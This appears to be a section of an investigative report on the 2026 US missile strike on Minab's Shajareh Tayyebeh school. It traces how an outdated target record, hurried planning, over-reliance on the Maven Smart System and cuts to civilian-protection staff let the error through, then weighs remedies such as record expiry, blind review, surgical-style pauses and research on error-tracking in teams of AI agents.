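The rates in these experiments should not be read as estimates for a military headquarters. Researchers can score most of these tasks because the answer is known, but a targeting staff often learns the answer late or never. The agents also had no enemy trying to deceive them, no gunfire outside and no superior waiting for a recommendation. Most of the teams consisted of three to five language models.

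Some of the comparisons are more likely to carry over than the rates. When an error is in material that everyone shares, or enters at a point through which all the work passes, no person or program has a correct version to compare it with. These effects depend mainly on who can see which information, and they match what happened in Belgrade, where reviewers on several staffs relied on the same outdated records.

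An error in a military database is more like the outdated notice than a mistake about photosynthesis. A building's use as a supply depot is a local fact that can change in a week, and general knowledge isn't enough to detect the change. The encouraging results from the chains that corrected themselves therefore apply best to mistakes of reasoning or common knowledge, such as confusing two types of aircraft. They give much less reason to expect a second model to notice an old address.

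People can also do things that the agents mostly could not, such as ask for a new photograph, refuse to sign, or telephone a colleague, as the officer who doubted the Belgrade target did. But they can also defer to the machine, as participants in the automation experiments often did. Adding people to a chain of models could therefore reduce its errors or give those errors more authority.

A closer test would use trained staff in an exercise. Organisers could put an outdated entry into a database, show it to one team in some runs and to every team in others, and record who looked for outside evidence and how long they took. They would also need to count the correct targets that staff rejected. Researchers have begun to test remedies on language models, such as tracking where each claim came from and repairing the agent that does the most damage.

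## The strike on the Minab school, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American planners had aimed the missiles at the building. Their records still listed it as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, although walls had separated it from the base for about nine years.

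The outdated record worked much like the false notices that researchers planted in teams of AI agents. Unlike those teams, though, the organisation had the correct information, and at least one person had written it down.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the chain comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, whose sources include officials directly involved in the investigation. CNN's reporting, including Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, also relies on unnamed sources. The two outlets may share some sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

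| When | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Walls and a separate entrance divide the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| 2019–2026 | Others review the building several times, but nobody corrects the record | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | Senior commanders approve targets despite warnings that the records are old | Unnamed officials |
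| Before the war | The site becomes a recommended first-day target in Maven Smart System | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | No civilian-protection specialist reviews the site | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school | Video, satellite images, weapons specialists and a UN inquiry |

Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor reported 156 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports this as the total, but Cohen reports it as the number of children killed, plus 14 adults. By any of these counts, the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

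### A school on part of an old base

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base stand in one compound. By 2016 a fence runs between them and the school has its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work ended in about 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, with assembly rows and play markings on the ground.

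The school was identifiable from public information. Military Times notes that it had a website and was active on social media, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings. Unlike the embassy in Belgrade, it had distinguishing features visible in satellite images, so a careful look at one recent image might have been enough to identify it.

The age of the images may not have been the main problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing The New York Times, reports that the planners used images that were seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the wall and the painted playground were already there. Newer images would then have helped only if someone had looked at them without assuming that the base's boundary was unchanged.

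Former officials describe the same difficulty in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A reviewer who thought the area was military and did not compare old pictures with new ones would have had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti calls the changes in the images subtle, whereas Just Security calls the building's features strong visual markers of a school. Both descriptions could be fair, because a new wall inside a large compound is easy to miss, but a painted playground, once noticed, is hard to explain as part of a naval base.

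The record may also have been right about the base and wrong about only one building in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, gives each target a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* supposes that the whole compound had one such number, and that planners marked aiming points on its buildings, including the future school, for a contingency plan that was then set aside. The essay presents this as a guess. If it is right, later reviewers could have correctly confirmed that the site was an active base without noticing that one of the aiming points was now a school.

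### The 2019 note and the databases

In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and nobody passed the information on to commanders.

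That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, as the first section described. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. When a building changes, its record stays out of date until somebody notices the change, finds the right entry and types in the new facts.

DIA is replacing MIDB with MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which should automate much of this work. The replacement is years late. The Decoder reports that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. When reporters asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson answered only in general terms, referring to the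 thorough work of the agency's analysts.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, gave reporters another reason for the neglect. He said targeting had declined as a career while the military spent two decades concentrating on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Tenet had made a similar complaint after the Belgrade embassy bombing.

Reviewers looked at the building several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. According to a letter to the defence secretary, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews took place in peacetime, presumably under much less pressure than the planners faced in February 2026.

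The reviewers probably all worked from the same record and asked the same question, perhaps whether the Revolutionary Guard still used the compound. They could have answered it correctly every time.

Linking the analyst's tool to MIDB would have been the simplest remedy, but it might not have been enough. The public accounts do not quote the analyst's note and differ on what it said, though most describe it as a remark about changes at the site. Later reviewers would have had reason to remove the target if the note had said "now a school", but only to look again if it had said "new wall, northwest corner".

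### Warnings about old records

CNN reported that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted users to reverify outdated intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026). Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

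The reviewers of the Belgrade strike in 1999 had no sign that the location was uncertain. If CNN is right, people with the authority to stop the Minab strike knew of the uncertainty and decided to accept it.

However, an age warning is weak evidence about any particular building, because it shows only that nobody has checked the record lately, and many old records of military bases are still correct. The commanders would have learned about the school only by responding to the warning and ordering a check. The school was in a fixed building, so planners could have postponed that strike while analysts looked at it. They wanted to move quickly to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. But they could have attacked the recently checked targets first and left the others for later in the week.

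Two further checks might have found the school. One was target vetting, which American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether anyone at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, asked for it.

The other check was a last look at each target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Albergotti's sources say that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally refer the target to software that compares satellite images for changes. The software is best at finding changes that people overlook, but it would have examined the school only if a person had already noticed something odd. The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment had the same problem with their gauges.

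### Minutes instead of hours

Staff fed the uncorrected record, along with many others, into Maven Smart System, which listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and judge how each served the aims of the operation. Officials involved in the investigation said that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

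It is hard to tell how much the lost hours mattered. People can prepare a list without verifying each building on it, and slower reviews had already missed the school several times. But people who spend an afternoon on a list have more chances to open a map, recognise a name or ask a colleague than they would in a process that takes minutes and leaves time only for its built-in checks.

The investigators also found that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear, but they would have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. This form of automation bias leads to errors of omission. FirstEnergy's operators made the same mistake in 2003 after their alarms stopped working.

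This finding does not fit easily with CNN's account, in which the system did produce warnings. The warnings may have appeared in MIDB or MARS but never reached the people using Maven. Or senior commanders may have dismissed them before passing the work to their staff, who then received a list that seemed already approved. The first problem would call for carrying warnings from one program to the next, and the second for limiting who can override them.

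Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. So Palantir may be right about its obligations even if the investigators are also right that a mistaken belief about Maven helped the error go uncorrected.

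### The civilian-protection teams

The specialists most likely to ask who else used the area had mostly lost their jobs. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent and study civilian harm. About 200 people once did this work, roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Straight Arrow News, which cites ProPublica. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created a Pentagon office for the purpose.

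Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, though it later regained a few posts. OPB dates the cuts to 2025, soon after Hegseth took office, while Military Times dates the cuts at the Center of Excellence and Centcom to February 2026.

Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed a lack of staff and a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations. The teams' reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine in recent years. Specialists would map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate how many people were likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it.

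Of the missing checks, this one probably had the best chance of working, because mapping a neighbourhood starts from the people who live and work there rather than the target record. Someone who searched for schools in Minab would have found the school's website. The officials said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts, which is reasonable, because a specialist who relied only on the military's own list of protected sites would have missed the school if nobody had added it.

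The number of targets would have been a problem even for the original team. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would require 500 hours of work. Ten people working ten-hour days would need five days, so commanders would have had to involve them about a week before the war. One person would need 50 days and could not realistically have covered the list.

### The strike itself

The most detailed evidence about the attack comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which published its findings on 17 September 2026. As quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved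 after the first explosion.

The mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a missile that missed the base, or debris or blast from an attack next door, either of which would have placed the error much later in the chain. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States used in this war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Images show a walled site with its own entrance, which is hard to reconcile with his description. Even if the rest of the compound was a legitimate target, that would not explain why planners aimed two missiles at the school. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the building for military purposes.

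### Old data or too much trust in software

People began arguing about the cause within days. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Six days later, Albergotti reported that former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people for failing to notice the changes or to add public information to the database.

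The evidence strongly supports their argument. The record was wrong years before Maven handled it, and a correct record would have taken the school off the list. Albergotti also describes AI as mainly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site planners had long known about. *27 Years Later* reaches a similar view but allows that Maven and Claude may have made the rush to 1,000 targets possible.

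Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation did not speak publicly until September, and then only anonymously. They listed old intelligence among the causes but also named hurried planning, cuts to civilian protection and over-reliance on AI. They had access to evidence that the former officials probably lacked in March. But their report was still secret, and they said they were limited in what they could share, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

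Much of this disagreement disappears when the source of the error is separated from the failure to catch it. The error came from old data made by people. Speed, trust in Maven and the missing reviews may explain why nobody corrected it in the last few weeks before the strike. An army that prepared its target list by hand could well have hit the same school, since earlier reviewers had often missed the error. But it would also have prepared fewer targets, and the school might not have been on the first day's list.

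Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can read far more than people can and even an internet search would have turned up the school. That may be true of a system designed to search, but the version of Maven in use in February had access to more than 150 data sources and still recommended the site. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, so such a check was feasible but apparently missing at the time of the strike.

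Shanahan, who introduced the technology, put the responsibility on the command, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, neither the accuracy of the database nor the quality of the software relieves a commander of that duty. Verification is also a legal duty. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

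### Negligence or recklessness

Amnesty International said the attackers had been grossly negligent in planning if they did not know the building was a school. It said that if they knew a school stood beside the base and attacked without precautions, such as waiting until night, when the classrooms would be empty, they had been reckless and may have committed a war crime.

The UN mission's conclusion falls between these. The mission found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence", but it did not find that the planners knew about the school. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission held that American forces struck the building while "aware of a substantial risk" that it was civilian. It found reasonable grounds to believe this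 was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

Whether the risk was substantial depends partly on whether it is counted per strike or across the whole target list. Suppose commanders approve 300 targets whose records are out of date, and one such record in 200 conceals a civilian site. The risk in any single strike is 0.5%, which a hurried commander might call small, but the chance that at least one of the 300 strikes hits a civilian site is about 78%. A commander who overrides the warnings for a whole list therefore accepts a much larger risk than the risk of any single strike. The true figures for Iran are not public. A fair judgement would depend heavily on them, and on proof that the warnings existed and that commanders saw them.

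As far as is known, the mission had no access to the Pentagon's evidence. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It interviewed 73 people for a report that also covered Iran's repression of protesters, and it used satellite images, videos and analysis of the weapons. This evidence can establish what hit the school and where the missiles were aimed, but it is less suited to showing what American officers knew.

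Reuters reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the officials who described the Pentagon investigation mentioned only an old record of a naval facility. Both accounts could be true if the report of a commander raised the priority of a site already on the target list. In that case, both the record and the report needed to be verified, and the report would have gone out of date within hours.

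The White House dismissed the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. The findings are not legally binding, but prosecutors could use them in an international court.

### After the strike

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March newspapers were reporting the preliminary finding that Centcom had built the coordinates from outdated DIA data (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026). One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info".

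The military normally assesses a strike in three phases. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. For Minab, staff finished both within a week. By that narrow measure the strike succeeded, as did the bombing of the wrong depot described in the first section. In the third phase, analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this phase by early July, although his sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

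They suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation had replaced the third phase and that the two could not run together. One of the sources said both could have gone ahead.

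Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead that investigation, a sensible way to keep it independent. But the report went to Centcom in April, and the command restricted it to a few officers. According to CNN's sources, the interviews contained lessons that could have helped commanders still ordering strikes on Iran. If other records had the same fault, the people using them could not learn of it from this case. An official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

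### The unpublished report and Congress

On 10 March a White House spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. In May Cooper said the investigation was nearly finished. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us", and in July he said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. He also conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have been responsible.

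In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version of the Pentagon's report on the strike and a plan to prevent a recurrence (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said Hegseth's advisers intended to wait until after the elections, at the earliest, to release it. By then, officials had been describing the report as nearly complete for several months.

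Nothing had changed after the elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on an article in The Atlantic, noted that officials had still not named the causes of the strike. After the Belgrade bombing, by contrast, the CIA's director publicly explained the error to Congress within three months.

In October, The Straits Times reported that Congress was still trying to force the report's release. The House Armed Services Committee had put a provision in the annual defence policy bill that would give the Pentagon 30 days to send the committee its final report. The Senate's draft would also require the release of the Minab report and of other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text.

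Under the House wording, the 30 days begin when the Pentagon completes the report, so it could comply indefinitely by never declaring the work finished. The Pentagon has answered every inquiry by saying that the investigation is still going on. The provision also requires delivery to the committee but not publication, so the families in Minab and the analysts who maintain the database might not learn what went wrong even if the report arrived on time.

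## Attempts to catch errors earlier, 2021–2026

The record that led to two missiles hitting the Minab school was wrong for about nine years before anyone acted on it. For nearly all of that time, someone could have checked it without delaying anything. Since the Kabul strike of 2021, officials, companies and researchers have proposed or built several ways to catch such errors sooner. No military seems to have published a trial showing how many wrong targets any of these methods prevents, so the best measurements come from fingerprint examination, surgery and teams of AI models.

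### Records with dates and expiry

The easiest way to reduce data errors is to attach a source and a date to every record. An analyst would then read "depot, from a satellite image of March 2019" instead of "depot". This takes seconds for a new record but can take hours for an old one if nobody wrote down where the information came from.

A date on a target record helps only if it changes what people do. Commanders overrode warnings about old records before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources. An expiry date is stronger because the record drops off the target list on a set day unless somebody renews it. A commander could still make an exception, but only for a named target and with the commander's name logged.

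Renewing records takes a modest amount of work in peacetime. If a database holds 10,000 records and each expires after two years, analysts must renew 5,000 a year, or about 20 each working day, which takes ten hours at half an hour each. Busy analysts may renew records without looking at anything new, as reviewers apparently did with the school. The two years should therefore run from the date of the latest evidence, not the latest review, so that a hasty review doesn't make an old record look current.

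The Pentagon has adopted similar rules for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified input. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models and significant datasets they used. Target recommendations could also be treated as unverified input, although targeting staff cannot test a strike harmlessly the way developers can test code.

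### Automatic comparison with images and public maps

Software could also compare each record with recent images and public maps. The US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcement in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for automatic checks against sites such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. The doctrine envisages AI that compares target data from several platforms to test whether the data are true. This would be an independent check only if the platforms had collected the data separately, rather than copying the same MIDB entry.

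A map check could save work even though it would produce many false alarms. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five civilian buildings. The software flags four of them, leaving the fifth on the list undetected, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 995, or about 100. Analysts then have about 104 files to examine, only four of which contain a real error. At half an hour each, this takes 52 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list, so six analysts could finish in a day.

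Analysts who find nothing in 96% of the flagged files may start dismissing the flags. Ahmed and colleagues call this alert fatigue, and warn more generally that a remedy for one risk can worsen another. For example, explaining an AI's advice in detail can overload people and make them more likely to accept it. Public maps also contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the list.

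Palantir has added a checking function to Maven since the Minab strike. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would disqualify the target and flags inconsistencies. The only public evidence that it works is one unnamed person's statement to the Los Angeles Times that it has caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many targets it examined, how many of its flags were correct or how many errors it missed.

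The function's value depends on which sources it can access. It could have found a contradiction if it had access to the analyst's 2019 note or the school's website, but might have found a consistent record if it checked only the official database. The function could also make staff less careful. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information even before it had this function, and they now have a better reason to rely on it.

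### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Forensic science has measured blind review, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints and missed a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person.

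Several examiners had judged each pair separately, so the researchers could work out which errors another examiner would have caught. Independent examination detected all the false matches and most of the missed matches. But there were only six false matches, too few to show that one extra examiner would nearly always catch such an error.

Knowing an earlier conclusion can bias a review. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a false match. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The sample was tiny, but each examiner judged the same prints both times, so differences in skill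 between examiners cannot explain the change.

These results apply only partly to targeting. Fingerprint examiners have the evidence they need in the prints, but a second analyst working blind from the depot's folder would still read "depot" there.

A targeting staff could give the second analyst a recent image with the label hidden and ask what the building appears to be. This would remove the first reviewer's influence and add new information. An analyst who saw the Minab site this way would have had no reason to expect a naval base and might have noticed the painted playground. Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes per image would take about 167 hours. The method would have been less useful in Belgrade, because the embassy had no visible markings.

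### Looking for contrary evidence

Intelligence services have long taught analysts to look for evidence against their own conclusions. In a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and focus on what would rule each one out.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on working intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Analysts recently trained in it judged the usefulness of information better than colleagues without the training, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% by mathematically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combining the estimates of several analysts.

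The analysts in this experiment received all the information they needed, so it tested how they reasoned, not whether they would search for more. The problem at Minab was mainly inadequate searching. Requiring analysts to find one piece of outside evidence, such as a business listing or a recent photograph, might therefore work better than requiring them to fill in a table, but this has yet to be tested.

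### Authority to stop

A reviewer who finds an error also needs the power to act on it. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had good information but could only telephone strangers. Surgical teams have tested a related measure, a compulsory pause. Under the World Health Organization's checklist, the team stops before the first cut to confirm aloud the patient, the operation and the place on the body. Anyone present can raise a concern.

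*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by Urbach and colleagues, reported little change across 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate barely changed. Staff in Ontario may have completed the checklist without pausing, or their hospitals may have had less room to improve.

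Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators of military AI to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Ontario's experience is a reason for caution, because with thousands of targets the review could easily be reduced to filling in a form. They also want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. This seems more promising, provided that person can halt the strike and has time to investigate whether they should.

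Giving more people the power to stop a strike also produces more mistaken stops. If ten people can each halt a strike, and each independently and wrongly halts 0.5% of valid strikes, about 49 of every 1,000 valid strikes will be delayed. An hour's delay is tolerable if the target is a warehouse, but not if it is an incoming missile.

### Tracing failures before deployment

Engineers can look for weak points before anyone uses a system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

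1. Draw a diagram of what the people and the machine each do, in order.
2. Mark every point where one passes information to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point, such as output that is inaccurate, unstable or overconfident.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Their example is an imaginary airport where an AI recommends changes to the landing schedule. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to speed up the landing of an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

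Suppose the controller cannot understand the AI's recommendation in time. Tracing forward, the analysts find that the controller loses the time the AI was meant to save. If this happens often, the controller may start ignoring the AI or accepting its plans without understanding them. Tracing back, the analysts find two possible causes. The AI may be working with unusual data near the limits of its design, or small changes in the data may keep changing its recommended order.

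Each cause has a different possible repair. Designers could add a warning when conditions approach the system's limits, although this is hard to detect. They could also keep the recommendation unchanged until the new order is better by a set margin. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which might have drawn attention to the Army targeter who kept clicking "accept".

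The method requires analysts to ask whether users intend to use the output as the designers meant them to, a question that closely fits Minab. Asking this about Maven could have exposed the gap between what some Centcom staff expected of it and what Palantir had promised. However, the method has no measured effect so far, and it depends on analysts imagining the right failures. Perrow's argument about unforeseen interactions applies to it as much as to any other safety analysis.

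### Tracking claims and choosing where to add evidence

The experiments on AI teams give firmer numbers. Xie and colleagues, whose planted notice reached nearly every agent, also built a defence against such errors. It adds a layer to the agents' messages that tracks where each claim came from and whether it has been confirmed, and it intervenes when an error starts to spread, without changing which agents communicate with each other. The defence prevented the error from taking hold by the end of at least 89% of runs, but it required extra processing.

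How well a tracking layer would work in targeting depends on the kind of error. Xie and colleagues distinguish claims that contradict the evidence an agent has received from claims that contradict the facts. An analyst who calls a building a depot because an outdated database lists it as one is faithful to the evidence but wrong about the building. A tracking layer could show that five matching reports all came from one database entry, which would stop people from counting them as five confirmations, but it would need an outside source to reveal the building's present use.

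Yu and colleagues tested where to add such a source. Their method compares a team's work with a reference run and estimates how much of each agent's decline comes from the agents before it. Suppose the first agent's performance falls by 0.20 and the second's by 0.30, and the first agent's decline accounts for 0.18 of the second's 0.30. Only 0.12 then began with the second agent, compared with 0.20 for the first, so the first agent gets the additional documents even though the second declined more overall.

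Adding documents at one stage chosen this way raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The comparison teams looked nothing up, so much of the gain may come from having documents rather than from choosing the right stage. Even so, the result suggests that an organisation could use one good outside check at the stage where errors usually begin, instead of giving every reviewer a separate source. It would need reliable past cases to identify that stage.

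### Rules on human judgement

The Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. According to the Department of War, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

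Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. It therefore applies to a drone that selects its own target but not to software that recommends a target to a person. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software, require legal reviews of the software and keep logs that investigators can audit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software running a kill chain is itself a weapon system.

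The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have appeared publicly. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI but orders its faster adoption.

The April targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible whatever tools they use. Today a person starts an action, but the doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI starts it while a person monitors, a change similar to switching the Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

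Guidance is even weaker when it is not binding, as with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close.

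Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations* (Güldoğan, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Adam Schiff that would require people in the chain of command to take responsibility for any use of lethal technology. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill includes a provision with a similar aim, added by Senator Mark Kelly. The House version, which passed in July, would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

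Incident reports could be especially useful for learning which checks work. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three senators cited a public report that an American command had called off an operation after AI-generated falsehoods entered its intelligence. If the report is correct, somebody caught the error before anyone acted on it, and other commands would benefit from knowing who noticed it and how.

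### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test the department's account of its safeguards.

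The witnesses' central warning, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, was that a person's approval may not amount to control. The Minab strike supports them, because people approved that target and a law requiring human approval would not have changed the outcome. A stronger rule would specify what the person must have seen before approving, such as evidence from outside the target database and the date of that evidence. Investigators could then check compliance from the log, which is much easier than deciding whether somebody exercised "appropriate" judgement.

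### The cost of delay

Military officials object that checks cause delays, which can also kill people. The Pentagon has made this argument part of its policy on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a directive of 28 September that requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The directive also bars military services from repeating a safety review of the same equipment for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

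That rule makes sense for equipment, because its makers usually know when they have changed it, but it would work poorly for targets, because strike planners cannot rely on being told when a target changes.

The objection is strongest when a threat is already on its way. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot wait for a second analyst, so its checks have to come earlier, in software design and training. But suppose the target is a building, an old record of it has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would reveal the error 80% of the time, and a mistaken strike would kill 100 people. The check would save eight lives on average. Waiting for it would be worse only if the delay were expected to cause more than eight deaths, which is possible if the target is a missile launcher preparing to fire but unlikely if it is a warehouse.

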